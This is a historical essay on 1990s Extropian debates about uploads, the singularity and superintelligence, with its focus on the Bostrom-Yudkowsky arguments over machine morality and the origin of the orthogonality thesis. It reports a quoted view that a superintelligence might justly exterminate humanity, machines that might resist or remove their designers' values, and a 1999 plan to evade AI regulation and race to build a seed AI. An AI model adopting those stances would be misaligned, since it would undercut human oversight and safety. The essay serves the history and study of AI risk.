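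Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, a copy's loan repayments and running costs come to $5,000, and an uploaded lawyer would accept living on another $3,000. These figures are invented, but the reasoning is Hanson's. Another copy of her is worth making at any wage above $8,000. Each copy adds a competitor and lowers the wage slightly, so the copying continues until the wage reaches $8,000. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, many of the human ones have lost their work, and a large share of the profession consists of copies of one woman. This would happen even if only a few uploads were willing to copy themselves, provided there were too many of them to agree to keep wages up. If computers get cheaper, the wage can fall further.

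Hanson argued that trades in which no upload had any training would not be safe from upload competition for long, since copies could borrow money to learn them. Lenders would look for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay. Selection would then shape values as it had once shaped bodies, but faster. Hanson expected most uploads to end up as copies of a few originals who would work hard for little and regard the loss of a copy as not much worse than forgetting a party because they had been too drunk. They would give up every comfort that didn't pay for itself, but he did not expect them to become as poor as possible, because a worker too poor to work well earns less to spend on new copies.

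Hanson was fairly optimistic about this. He expected wages to fall but total wealth to rise, so a person who owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. He advised readers to spread their savings over mutual funds and property, and to sell part of their future wages if possible. But many people own little except their ability to work. Hanson suggested taxing uploads to compensate the losers, though he noted that politicians often fail to find such bargains and that, if each copy is counted as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

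He also considered whether uploads might take over by force, and responded by asking, "What if short people revolt tonight, and kill all the tall people?" Short people don't do this, he argued, because once killing by group starts, nobody knows which group is next, and because some of their best friends are tall. He argued that revolts come more often from people whom society keeps apart, so he recommended letting uploads live, work and trade with everyone else, and thought it especially unwise to treat them as property. A footnote extends the argument to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt".

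That is good advice, but it would be hard to follow if Hanson's own figures are right. He calculated that an upload could live in a human-shaped body 7 mm tall, use about 16 watts, and move and think some 260 times as fast as we do. A one-minute chat with one of us would seem to the upload to last more than four hours, which would make friendship difficult. Unlike short people, uploads might also outnumber the rest of us a thousand to one within a year.

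Hanson did not want to slow uploading down either. If governments delayed it, computers would keep improving, so the first uploads would be faster and cheaper to copy. They would fill more of the jobs before anyone could catch up. He concluded that delay would make the change more sudden and unequal, and that people should consider speeding up the research.

### Moravec's diver

Hanson's scenario depends on AI being very hard, but Moravec assumed that it wasn't. In a note sent with the text, he said he wrote *Pigs in Cyberspace* before a 1992 talk to the American Library Association. *Extropy* printed it in March 1993, according to Carnegie Mellon's publication record.

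*Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) begins with robots spreading through space. As the empty territory runs out, they compete by making better use of what they already have, until nearly all matter is doing useful computation. Programs share this "cyberspace" with human minds that have moved out of their brains, a process Moravec calls downloading. They all sell work to buy memory and computing time. Those who don't earn enough shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

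Moravec argued that human minds would do badly in cyberspace because they need bodies. People who float in a dark, silent tank start to hallucinate within about twelve hours, so an upload would need a simulated body in simulated surroundings to stay sane. A chess program needs neither, because it works directly on a compact description of the position and doesn't represent the wooden pieces or the opponent. Moravec imagined similar programs for physics, engineering and business that had become at least as clever as people.

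Moravec estimated that a human mind would take 10^15 bits, and supposed that a body and its surroundings would take a thousand times as much again. An uploaded human who kept both would have to pay for about a thousand times more memory than the mind alone needs. Translation would add to this handicap. The upload's software would have to turn an account entry into a pile of gold coins so that the mind could see it, and the mind would then have to turn the coins back into an idea. Moravec compared the result to someone in a deep-sea diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins.

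Moravec thought a few people might survive by selling art with a human flavour. The rest would have good reason to economise. They could start by dropping the simulated body and keeping only the details they notice. They would still be slower than the AIs, so they might buy replacement parts for their own thinking, one at a time. Moravec expected the resulting mind to be wonderfully clear, but said it could "in no sense be considered any longer human".

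An economist might point out that even an inefficient worker can earn some income through trade, but that income may not cover a bill a thousand times larger than everybody else's. A better objection to Moravec's argument is that people could live on what they own. A human mind with savings and secure property rights would not have to outcompete anyone, and Moravec's article hardly considers owners. He also assumed that the market would stay open to every newcomer and that no law would protect the slower minds.

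The two forecasts can both be right because they cover successive periods. Hanson wrote that the age of uploads would end once human-level AI became cheap enough, and he declined to guess much beyond that point. Moravec's article describes what comes afterward, when Hanson's uploads would be as clumsy as people in diving suits.

### "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

On 18 November 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky, aged 17, announced two new web pages to the list that he thought would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". One was a guide to enhancing human intelligence. The other, *Staring Into the Singularity*, was about how futile it is to discuss life after the singularity. According to his announcement, *Sites* (1996), that page included the "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

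Ten days later he copied to the list a letter to a technologist whom *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology. In the letter, *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he told the man that human history would end in less than thirty years. The calculation goes like this:

1. A human brain performs about 10^17 operations a second, and computers in 1996 managed 10^12, a gap of 100,000 times.
2. Computing power doubles every eighteen months. Closing the gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, which gives late 2021.
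3. From then on computers do the research, and the eighteen months are eighteen months of *their* time. Each doubling makes them twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long.
4. Eighteen months, plus nine, plus four and a half, and so on adds up to three years. Computing power "goes to infinity" in about 2025.

Yudkowsky admitted in the same letter that these arguments were "totally implausible". Bacteria also double quickly, he wrote, but a dish of them doesn't outweigh the world in four days. The comparison is limited, though, because bacteria can't think.

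Some members disliked Yudkowsky's enthusiasm. Most of their posts are best known from the lines he quoted in his reply, *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), which is addressed to "Lyle and More" but doesn't show who wrote which line. One said that there is no heaven and there will be no singularity, and that a good posthuman future would take hard work. Another saw "all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity". A third just hated "this silly meme". The complaint about passivity also appears in More's principles, as an objection to waiting for gifts from superior forces. On the same day, 2 December, Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, warned against naive extrapolation. He pointed out that Moore's law, the rule behind step 2, had originally specified a doubling every twelve months, and that a 1961 magazine article already contained many of the ideas behind the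 singularity.

Yudkowsky replied that he was the one doing the work. He divided problems into those people must solve before the singularity, such as how to raise intelligence, and those that the "Powers", the minds that come afterwards, would solve in seconds. He put the question of whether the Powers would be ethical in the second group, and his answer was "of course". He based his claim that nobody can foresee a greater mind largely on personal experience. He had read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for years, kept finding things he had missed, and concluded that he could never match its author.

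That doesn't support hurrying. If nobody can predict what a greater mind will do, nobody can predict that it will be ethical, and the case for getting there as fast as possible depends on that prediction. The only catastrophe he mentioned in the post was nanotechnology turning the Earth into "gray goo", and he gave it as a reason to make smarter people sooner.

At the end of December a member who said his IQ was 160 wrote that a good part of humanity annoyed him daily, and that he couldn't imagine the patience an AI with an IQ of 1600 would need "to keep from starting Armageddon". In *SI* (1996), Yudkowsky answered by quoting a clergyman who had calculated the dimensions of the walls of heaven. Yudkowsky had a point, since irritation is a human habit that a machine might not have, but he did not ask whether a machine might have some other reason to start Armageddon.

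### The argument of September 1998

Hanson's critical discussion of Vinge spread to the list for two weeks in September 1998. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves 15 messages. Members disagreed about whether people can understand anything about posthumans and whether growth would suddenly take off.

Hal Finney, a programmer, responded to the popular comparison that we are to posthumans as insects are to us. He wrote that insects understand nothing but have a working model of the world. Butterflies flee from large animals, which helps them escape people with nets. Fleas and cockroaches have benefited greatly from humans without understanding human thoughts. Similarly, we might predict a few simple things about posthumans while missing nearly everything that matters to them. Finney thought Hanson's reasoning from evolution and selection might be knowledge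 of this kind.

Mike Lorrey thought of the singularity as a horizon, which moves away as you approach it. He reasoned that people who grow more intelligent also see further ahead, so they will always think of themselves as human and of the incomprehensible part as still to come. Vinge agreed that it might look this way to those who go through the change, but he preferred "singularity" because the change could be as large as that from a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, to a human. He wrote that a child in some sense contains the embryo it came from, but nobody would say that the embryo had merely moved its horizon. He also suspected that minds spread over many computers might not have lasting selves, in which case there would be no "us" to go through the change.

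Damien R. Sullivan argued that superhuman intelligence already existed in the form of companies. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, he argued, but companies, held together by prices, contracts and writing, routinely make things too complex for any one mind. He thought direct links between brains would change individuals enormously, but that the resulting superhuman intelligence would work much as a large company does now and would still make mistakes. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who is easily confused with Sullivan in accounts of this debate, contributed only a joke about geeks and nerds to the surviving selection.

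Hanson asked for evidence that faster processors mean faster progress. He argued that growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, but had hardly changed as computers became vastly faster. Finney replied that computers might have little effect until they passed some threshold. If their combined power overtook that of all human brains in a few decades and kept growing, and if their methods were as good as ours, the world's ability to solve problems might grow with it. Hanson answered that this ability would then double about every two years. The world economy was then doubling every fifteen or twenty years, so this would be an astonishing boom, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough to match Vinge's prediction.

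Hanson then turned to Yudkowsky's argument that doubling times would shrink, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. It assumes that twice as much thinking halves the time to the next doubling. But the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the pace of hardware progress, and Hanson doubted that hiring twice as many computer researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

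How long the series lasts depends on the size of that effect. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the series ends after four years. If each doubling speeds up research by only a tenth, it ends after 22 years. If the speedup shrinks from one doubling to the next, the series may never end, leaving only ordinary growth.

Sullivan also argued that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and probably couldn't have managed without them. This feedback, which was supposed to cause an explosion, had been running for years and had produced steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason for the next step to be different.

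Yudkowsky conceded that his doubling story was an illustration and not a plausible scenario. He argued that once technology improves intelligence, the speed of progress depends on how far it has already gone, and human history is no longer a guide. This partly answers Sullivan, since chips had helped engineers without replacing them. But Yudkowsky didn't establish how strong the feedback would be, and instead relied on confidence in his own abilities. Given computing power equal to a brain and a Manhattan Project to assist him, he thought he could build a mind with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Two years earlier he had doubted that any unenhanced human could design an AI. He and Hanson resumed the dispute at greater length a decade later.

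Vinge thought a very "hard", or sudden, takeoff most likely, starting from large numbers of small linked processors. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage such complicated software. But he did not defend the ranking in detail, and Hanson gave up, writing "Uncle". Hanson had wanted a focused debate about one man's theory, and now thought it amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Yudkowsky summed up the fortnight in a parody of the King James Bible, in which "each man saw it as if he himself had invented it". In the parody, the mathematician sees models break down and the economist sees rapid but knowable growth.

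### Warnings and forecasts

None of the 15 posts argues that a superintelligence might harm people. Finney remarked in brackets that a society divided by different speeds of change might come to a catastrophic end. Mitchell Porter joked that he had settled every question by flipping a coin, and had found that a superintelligence would not raise humans to its own level and that whether it would leave them alone "remains uncertain".

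The magazine articles discuss harm more, though not always harm to humans. Hanson worried about lost wages and revolt, but also about pirates who might steal an upload and torture millions of copies into working as slaves. Moravec expected human minds to disappear and did not call it a danger. When the critic Mark Dery asked him in 1993 what his robots would do to society, he replied, as Goertzel quotes him, that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". On this evidence, More was right that Extropians had thought about "explosively evolving" AI, but they had thought much less about whether it would be "unfriendly".

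Their predicted dates have been inaccurate. Reboil's index lists seven forecasters in issue 15 (1995): Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge, Eric Drexler, FM-2030, Mark Miller, More and Szabo. Their subjects included indefinite lifespans and machines that consume asteroids and reproduce. Drexler's forecasts have been the least accurate. He expected complete molecular assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy in space by 2026, but none of this has happened. In 1992, Moravec had hoped for practical cleaning robots before the end of the decade, and robot vacuum cleaners went on sale slightly later, in the early 2000s.

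These should not be counted as many separate failures, because people who read one another's posts tend to make the same mistakes. Open Philanthropy (2016), a funder that reviewed old predictions about AI, found that about 70 per cent of those it had collected fell into three categories, one of them a "tight-knit group of futurists" from the 1990s.

The Extropians' predictions about software were more accurate. In a conversation reported by *Turing Church*, More recalled that the movement had anticipated cryptocurrency and smart contracts. The magazine supports his account, since Finney wrote about electronic cash in issue 10 and Szabo wrote about smart contracts in issue 16. However, both men were trying to build what they predicted, which made their predictions more likely to come true.

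The fastest supercomputers passed 10^17 operations a second in 2018, three years earlier than Yudkowsky had estimated. Computing power did not go to infinity three years after that, because a machine as powerful as a brain could not, by virtue of that power alone, do a researcher's job.

Hanson's guess about the order of events looks wrong so far, since programs now write code and draft contracts but nobody has uploaded a human brain. He still defended the guess in a later talk on his book *The Age of Em*. He had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human ability they had covered in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent, which at a constant pace means it would take two to four centuries to reach human ability. But in a 1994 footnote on how uploads without ordinary bodies would compete for work, he wrote that janitors' jobs should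 be safe for longer than programmers', which has turned out to fit AI rather well.

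## How did the list come to argue that a superintelligence might not be moral?

In December 1998, three months after the debate on Vinge, Nick Bostrom argued on the list that a superintelligence might not be moral. Bostrom, then in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was now 19 and wanted to let a superintelligence decide what was right. The thread was called "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?" (the Borg, in *Star Trek*, absorb everyone they meet into one collective mind). The two took up the question again in February and March 1999, in a thread about "posthuman mind control".

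### Yudkowsky's case for handing over the decision

Yudkowsky did not trust human goals, including his own. On 2 December, Yudkowsky (1998) told another member, Paul Hughes, that our emotions are left over from the days of hunter-gatherer tribes, and that anyone who puts survival first is "embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He wanted a goal that he could derive from logic alone. His argument ran roughly like this:

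1. Either something is worth doing or nothing is.
2. If nothing is, it makes no difference what we do, so we can ignore that case when we choose.
3. If something is, we don't know what it is.
4. A superintelligence could find out better than we can, and would then act on the answer.
5. So we should build a superintelligence.

This rested on a belief that moral questions have true and false answers, regardless of what anyone thinks about them. Yudkowsky told the list in January that he had no idea what the objective morality was, and that if he had known, he would not have needed superintelligences to tell him.

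He had a separate argument for hurrying. As technology improves, he said, it takes fewer resources either to start a singularity or to destroy the world, and one person with nanotechnology could do either. A small group might seize the technology to keep it from everyone else, but it would need so many researchers that one of them would cheat. Slowing progress would not remove these dangers, and it would give existing weapons more time to go off. He told Hughes that all we could do was "open up the box" and find out whether we live.

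### December 1998

On 4 December Bostrom attacked step 3. We may not know the moral facts in detail, he wrote, but probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If we know a few simple moral truths, one of them may be that people now alive should get the chance to survive the singularity. In that case it can't be right to cause a singularity without regard for their survival. If waiting a year would greatly improve everyone's chances, he argued, we should wait.

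Yudkowsky replied three hours later. He put the probability that such torture is "not right" at 90 per cent or more, and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. But he argued that if it is right to preserve the people now alive, superintelligences will see that and act on it, so humans don't have to plan for it. If superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, that would be a real problem, but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it". He didn't care morally when the singularity came, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so. He was in a hurry because the longer it took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first.

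Bostrom answered that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he couldn't see why that should become impossible above some threshold. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to tell good from bad, but thought that whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on how much weight it gave to morality. He concluded that designers should build in strong moral drives, attached to a moral system that values human survival highly, and take as many precautions as they have time for.

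The wicked geniuses are weak evidence by themselves, because they are all human and have the evolved instincts that Yudkowsky hoped to leave out of a machine. The distinction between knowing and wanting is a much stronger argument. Step 4 works only if seeing that an act is right produces a wish to do it, and that wish outweighs every other wish the mind has. In December Yudkowsky offered little support for this beyond saying that he couldn't see what else a superintelligence would do.

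On the morning of 6 December, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he and Bostrom were "basically in agreement" on Bostrom's first point, about moral knowledge. Thirty-eight minutes later, Yudkowsky (1998) called the proposal to build in moral drives "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that a machine able to work out what is good might find that it conflicts with its built-in values. He wanted to be as far away as the Magellanic Clouds when that happened, because the machine "might try to remove the source of the conflict". He had already argued in September that AIs under absolute orders would go insane.

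Yudkowsky then asked Bostrom to define "human". In his example, designers tell a superintelligence to keep humans alive but define the word too rigidly. The machine keeps people alive for billions and trillions of years, and forbids them to upload themselves or even relieve their own boredom. They scream until their minds are gone, and continue screaming after that. Yudkowsky said he would prefer a quick death. The machine carries out its instruction exactly, like the genies in Norbert Wiener's 1960 article, without malice or any mistake in its reasoning.

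Yudkowsky thought this would happen with other definitions too. As a machine improved itself, he argued, any error in its initial values would either cancel out or grow, and nobody could predict where a growing error would end up. He called built-in values "coercions" and gave them a 1 per cent chance of getting us to paradise. He thought people who enhanced their own intelligence would need the same coercions, and that making theirs last would cut the chance to one in ten thousand. He did not show how he arrived at either number.

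He proposed instead to program the AI to look for correct answers, whatever they turned out to be. He thought making sure it would be kind to humans was as immoral as torturing children to death. He said, in a passage Hughes quoted the same day, that he was willing to accept that exterminating humanity "may be the ethically correct thing to do", and that he would leave such decisions to superintelligence.

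Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that the designers should define a moral system that places great value on our survival and our gradual change into posthumans, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. Yudkowsky had asked what happens if we get it wrong, and Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're fucked." But he thought Yudkowsky's trap unlikely, and as a safeguard he suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that would only run us over if we tried to slow it down, and Bostrom proposed climbing on before it picked up speed and getting into the driver's seat.

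The democratic clause doesn't solve the problem it was meant to solve, because somebody still has to define "human descendants" and "democratic decision" for the machine. In Robin Hanson's world of uploads, one voter could make a million copies of herself before an election.

Bostrom's other, better reply was that we should favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because we want to survive and the universe has room for a few people who refuse to upload. He added that this would be sensible insurance on Yudkowsky's own view, since human life might turn out to have great moral value. By February Yudkowsky was making a similar argument. He would not let "selfish, badly programmed" machines of less than human intelligence wipe us out, because there was still some probability that we had intrinsic moral value.

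Their disagreement about delay followed from the one about motives. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year. A year spent working on the machine's values is worth it if the work raises the chance of a good outcome by more than about one percentage point. Bostrom thought the work might do that. Yudkowsky expected the machine to be moral without the work and the work to fail anyway, so in his view the year would be wasted. He wrote that circumstances could change how much harm a delay did, but could never make it helpful.

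Another member, John Clark, objected that nobody can outwit a mind vastly more intelligent than their own. Bostrom agreed that coercion was the wrong method. He wrote that you don't need any police if nobody wants to commit crimes, and he wanted to choose the machines' values so that they would not want to hurt us.

### Mind control, or bringing up children?

The argument started again in February 1999 over a sentence in a draft FAQ about transhumanism. The sentence suggested building tolerance and respect for human well-being into posthuman minds as part of an "inviolable moral code". Yudkowsky wanted to add that some people thought this would be a hideous mistake. Billy Brown, who quoted both versions, also objected to the original. He thought it recommended mind control over sentient beings, which was wrong, and that such control wouldn't work forever on minds that could rewrite themselves.

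Bostrom compared choosing a machine's values to raising children. He argued that changing an existing person against their will violates their rights, but parents who teach a child good values, or designers who choose the values of a machine they haven't built yet, are choosing which person will exist, so there is no earlier person to wrong. He also thought the machine would have no reason to resist. A being doesn't want to change its fundamental values, so the designers could leave the machine free to change them. According to Yudkowsky's reply, Bostrom's one condition was that the machine should first know precisely what it was doing, as you wouldn't let a small child experiment with dangerous drugs.

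Brown now suggested a compromise in which posthumans would start out with a thorough understanding of human moral codes and respect for them. Bostrom objected, "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there." He wanted respect for human rights to be as basic to posthumans as caring about their children is to most people.

Bostrom had one poor argument and one good one for assuming that a machine would keep the values it starts with. The poor one is in a passage that Brown quoted, where Bostrom said he was almost tempted to define a fundamental value as a preference you would not want to change. That would make the claim true by definition, but a designer still would not know whether kindness to humans would be one of those preferences. Yudkowsky noticed this and asked whether fundamental values were just "whatever values don't change".

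Bostrom argued that if you love humans, you won't choose to have a child who will hate and exterminate them. An agent judges any proposed change to its values by the values it has now, so it will usually see becoming a self that wants something else as a bad idea. But this applies only to changes that the agent chooses and whose results it can foresee. Bostrom accepted that values can change in other ways, and gave the example of puberty, which alters what people want without their deciding it. A machine that rewrites itself thousands of times might also end up with values it didn't choose.

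Yudkowsky offered himself as a counterexample to Bostrom's claim. He wrote that he was trying to abolish his survival instinct because evolution had produced it, which made it unlikely to match the right thing to do. His example doesn't refute Bostrom, since he was giving up one value to serve another that he ranked higher.

Brown's strongest point was that "do not harm humans" requires somebody to define "harm" and "human" for a machine, and that any definition will fail in unusual cases. Sometimes the rule will leave no permitted action, for example when a robot can save one person only by injuring another. An intelligent machine will also draw its own conclusions from the rule. It might blow up a McDonald's after extending "harming humans is wrong" to all living things, deciding that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person, and remembering that force is allowed to prevent murder.

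Bostrom thought that the problem would get easier again with a true superintelligence. Its designers could state its values in ordinary language and give it the desire to interpret them "the way its human creators intended them". For less advanced machines, such as house robots, he recommended cruder safeguards, including instincts that would block certain harmful actions. He later also recommended confining or closely monitoring AIs of about human level.

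He proposes giving superintelligences one desire instead of a long list of rules, which is an improvement if one desire is easier to instil than many. But the designers still have to instil it, and by his own argument a machine can understand what they meant without caring. They must also do it before the machine is clever enough to understand the instruction, because a finished superintelligence with a different goal would have no reason to accept a new one.

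### Does a superintelligence need goals at all?

Yudkowsky also claimed that posthumans would work out their own goals "totally independent of what goals they start with", and that he had shown this in a formal system. Bostrom answered, "What?!?" On 25 February Bostrom objected to the reasoning in steps 1 to 5. If we know nothing about objective values, he argued, then for all we know it is terrible to look for them, and building a superintelligence to do so might lead to the worst possible outcome. The argument can support an action only if we already know something about what is good.

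Yudkowsky thought we did. Two days earlier, he had written that joy is more likely to be good than pain, and that higher intelligence is more likely to lead to the best future. This rescues the argument, but it also justifies what Bostrom had asked for in December. If we can rely on our hunch about joy to start the search, we can also rely on our hunch that killing everyone is wrong to set limits on it. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, also found a gap in step 1. A goal can matter to one agent and nobody else, so "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" are not the only possibilities.

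Later that day, Yudkowsky offered to set objective morality aside and made the more radical claim that superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems at all, because these are an accident of how human minds are built. He argued that a mind that can reason about its own reasoning can make choices from what it knows, so its programmers don't need to give it any initial goals. He also thought that a goal inserted by itself would not last. Emotions control us because they come with their own beliefs and reflexes. Anger, for example, makes us want to hit somebody, but it also worsens our opinion of him. A bare goal would lack these beliefs and reflexes, so the machine's choices would change as its knowledge grew.

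The next day, Yudkowsky (1999) described two imaginary machines in *Comparative AI disasters* to make the difference clear. Both have the design he had published. The one he named after Bostrom starts with the goal of maximising joy and never checks whether it has a reason for that goal. The one he named after himself starts without a fixed goal and works towards one.

Bostrom replied that anything that behaves intelligently has goals by definition, because intelligent behaviour means smart, purposeful action. But he argued that a mind can do without emotions, and asked readers to imagine a shrewd military commander who feels nothing and does his job efficiently. The commander would still have a goal, because he has to know what outcome he is trying to bring about.

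Bostrom is right about the commander. His example counters a common reason for thinking that machines are harmless by showing that one can be dangerous without anger, ambition or any other feeling. His point about the meaning of words proves less than he wanted, though. If a goal is whatever explains an agent's choices, Yudkowsky's machine has goals too, but they aren't necessarily a separate part that designers can set and rely on.

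Bostrom described a machine that does have such a part. RatioBot lives on a computer screen and has a list that assigns a numerical value to every possible state of its small world. A second component simulates every possible sequence of its next ten moves, and RatioBot carries out the one that leads to the highest value. If it can move in four directions, there are just over a million sequences to check. An improved version, RatioBotII, also looks further ahead and sets itself subgoals. The subgoals change as it goes along but the list does not, and Bostrom calls the values on the list fundamental.

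Yudkowsky said that the human mind doesn't work that way. He argued that people's purposes are more like beliefs, because they have justifications and people drop them when the justifications fail. Bostrom "certainly" agreed that RatioBot was not a model of the human mind. But when Yudkowsky asked whether his fundamental values were true, Bostrom said he didn't understand the sentence.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom never settled this. Yudkowsky said that his own fundamental value was to "do what is right", and that an AI would keep that value for a considerable time. Bostrom thought this was almost empty, like telling somebody to do the best thing. Yudkowsky answered that it made a difference to him, since he would stop working towards the singularity if he came to think it was wrong. That is a fair reply for a person who already has ideas about right and wrong and cares about them, but a machine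 would have to get both the ideas and the caring from somewhere.

Bostrom also asked whether Yudkowsky, who objected to badly programmed subhuman machines wiping out humanity, would object to superhuman ones doing so. Yudkowsky was content to let superhuman minds judge for themselves, but said he would actively oppose any attempt. He reasoned that if they were intelligent enough to exterminate humanity without risk of a horrible mistake, they should be able to do it despite his opposition.

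### From a doubt to a thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom gave the standard statement of the thesis in his paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. The thesis is about which combinations are possible in principle, not which goals engineers are likely to produce.

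Bostrom claimed much less in December 1998. He doubted that superintelligence guaranteed morality, but someone could agree with him and still think that every superintelligence must want something recognisably human, such as power or knowledge. In February 1999 he went further and wrote of choosing human-friendly values over "indifferent or hostile" ones, which assumes that a superintelligence could have any of the three. He also told Yudkowsky that if you most want to spend your life playing the video game *Duke Nukem*, then it is rational for you to do so.

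The *Duke Nukem* remark comes close to the thesis, but it depends on the view that no preference is irrational in itself, which many philosophers reject. The 2012 version avoids this dispute by referring only to intelligence. Those philosophers can accept it and still call a machine devoted to a pointless goal irrational, as long as they admit that the machine could be very good at achieving that goal.

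RatioBot illustrates the thesis better than anything Bostrom said directly, because someone could replace every number on its list without impairing its search, or make the search a thousand times deeper without changing the list. Bostrom invented RatioBot to explain what he meant by "fundamental value", and he doesn't draw the general conclusion in any of his posts in these threads.

Yudkowsky later adopted the orthogonality thesis, which he had argued against. In a version that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes and answers, he claims that intelligence can serve any "compact" goal, that an AI can reason about the means to a freely chosen end, that AIs are not automatically nice, and that moral internalism is false. (Moral internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at least somewhat motivated to do it.) Caplan agrees that AIs are not automatically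 nice, but wrongly assumes that the other claims mean roughly the same thing. If every superintelligence had to be either a saint or a miser, AIs would not be automatically nice, but the orthogonality thesis would be false. In 1998 Bostrom had argued that AIs are not automatically nice, and had separated moral knowledge from motivation in a way that internalists would dispute, but the claim that intelligence can serve any goal came later.

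Bostrom (2006) published the practical conclusion in an academic journal article, *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*. He argued that a superintelligence might become too powerful to stop, so it is crucial that its designers give it human-friendly motivations.

### The problem of specifying values

Yudkowsky later judged that he had lost the argument about motives, but most of what he wrote about specifying values has held up better than Bostrom's replies. He saw that a machine could follow a reasonable-sounding instruction to a horrible result, that a small error might grow as the machine improved itself, and that designers can't foresee everything their own principles imply. Bostrom treated these mostly as problems to be handled with care and good safeguards. In his post of 4 March 1999, he called it an open question whether AIs would keep the values people gave them, but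 thought that with enough care we could "probably avoid" mistakes that would lead them to exterminate us.

In the same post, Bostrom answered Yudkowsky's question about what he would do if a superior being told him that all such beings shared his values except bliss. Bostrom said he might conclude that he had misdescribed what he wanted, because it is not easy to say exactly what you would want if you could have anything. This admission helps Yudkowsky's case, since a programmer will have trouble listing everybody's values if a philosopher can't reliably list his own.

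Yudkowsky mistakenly thought he could avoid the problem by leaving values out of the machine. His rule for programmers, the "Prime Directive of AI", was never to let "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into it. By the time he defended the rule in September 1998, Damien Broderick had already objected, in a message Yudkowsky quoted, that no limited mortal can know in advance what another intelligence will regard as arbitrary. Even if the machine is only instructed to find the correct morality, somebody has to specify what would count as a correct answer and make the machine pursue it.

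Yudkowsky later changed his mind about superintelligence "very radically", as Mindplex's *An extropian festival* puts it, but he kept the worry about definitions. In 1999 he was sure that a machine would replace any goals its programmers gave it, whatever they did to prevent it. By 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he was treating the stability of a self-modifying machine's goals as a technical problem for its designers to solve.

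## How did a campaign for the singularity turn into a warning about it?

While Yudkowsky was arguing with Bostrom about whether a superintelligence would be moral, he was also working out how to build one. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building it by 2010, and preferably by 2005. A team would write a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gains to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky said he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it, and that he meant to spend his life on the project.

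The deadline came from nanotechnology, which he thought was more likely than anything else to wipe out humanity. His own estimates suggested that AI would probably arrive too late. In March 1999 Lyle Burkhead, another member of the Extropians list, quoted him as estimating that an AI would most realistically take off in 2020 and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. His most optimistic date for the AI was 2006, three years after the earliest possible date for the war. Another member, den Otter, concluded that they needed a spacecraft.

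That month Yudkowsky (1999) told the list that people should create an AI "as fast as possible", almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. If, to use invented figures, humanity had a 1 per cent chance of surviving without an AI, building one would be the better bet even if it had only a 2 per cent chance of being friendly. His plan therefore did not depend on his belief that superintelligences would be moral, and he kept racing to build one for a couple of years after he gave up that belief.

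The argument depended on the war being nearly certain, and no such war has happened. It also assumed that the chance of a friendly machine was fixed, though more work on the machine might improve that chance.

Much of the plan concerned money and publicity. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, and companies would build an industry on it. In one of his better forecasts, Yudkowsky thought the first product should be a quiet assistant for programmers, because he believed people have no natural gift for reading code and work on it like "a blind painter". He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would pay for the later stages and that supercomputer owners would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when it was time to run the final program. He wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed, and thought the work might have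 to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

### An institute and a mailing list

In April 1999, Yudkowsky launched a mailing list for "Singularitarians" to pool their time, brains, influence and money (Yudkowsky, 1999). Another list, SL4, followed in February 2000, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded that July, when he was 20. He wrote in a note added to the plan that the institute's founding had made much of it obsolete. He now thought a seed AI would take fewer resources than he had supposed, so he dropped the plan's open-source project and industry and expected a private research team to build the entire seed AI.

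A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes a post of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky explained why the institute's name ended in "for Artificial Intelligence". He wrote that he would have liked to see research on making people more intelligent, but that it would have needed at least $100 million a year and a way around legal problems with the US drug regulator, while a few programmers would cost much less.

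SL4 stands for "shock level four", from a scale Yudkowsky made in 1999 that ranks people by which technologies they can discuss calmly. He based it on "future shock", the writer Alvin Toffler's phrase for the distress people feel when too much changes too fast.

| Level | Technologies a person can take calmly | Typical group |
|---|---|---|
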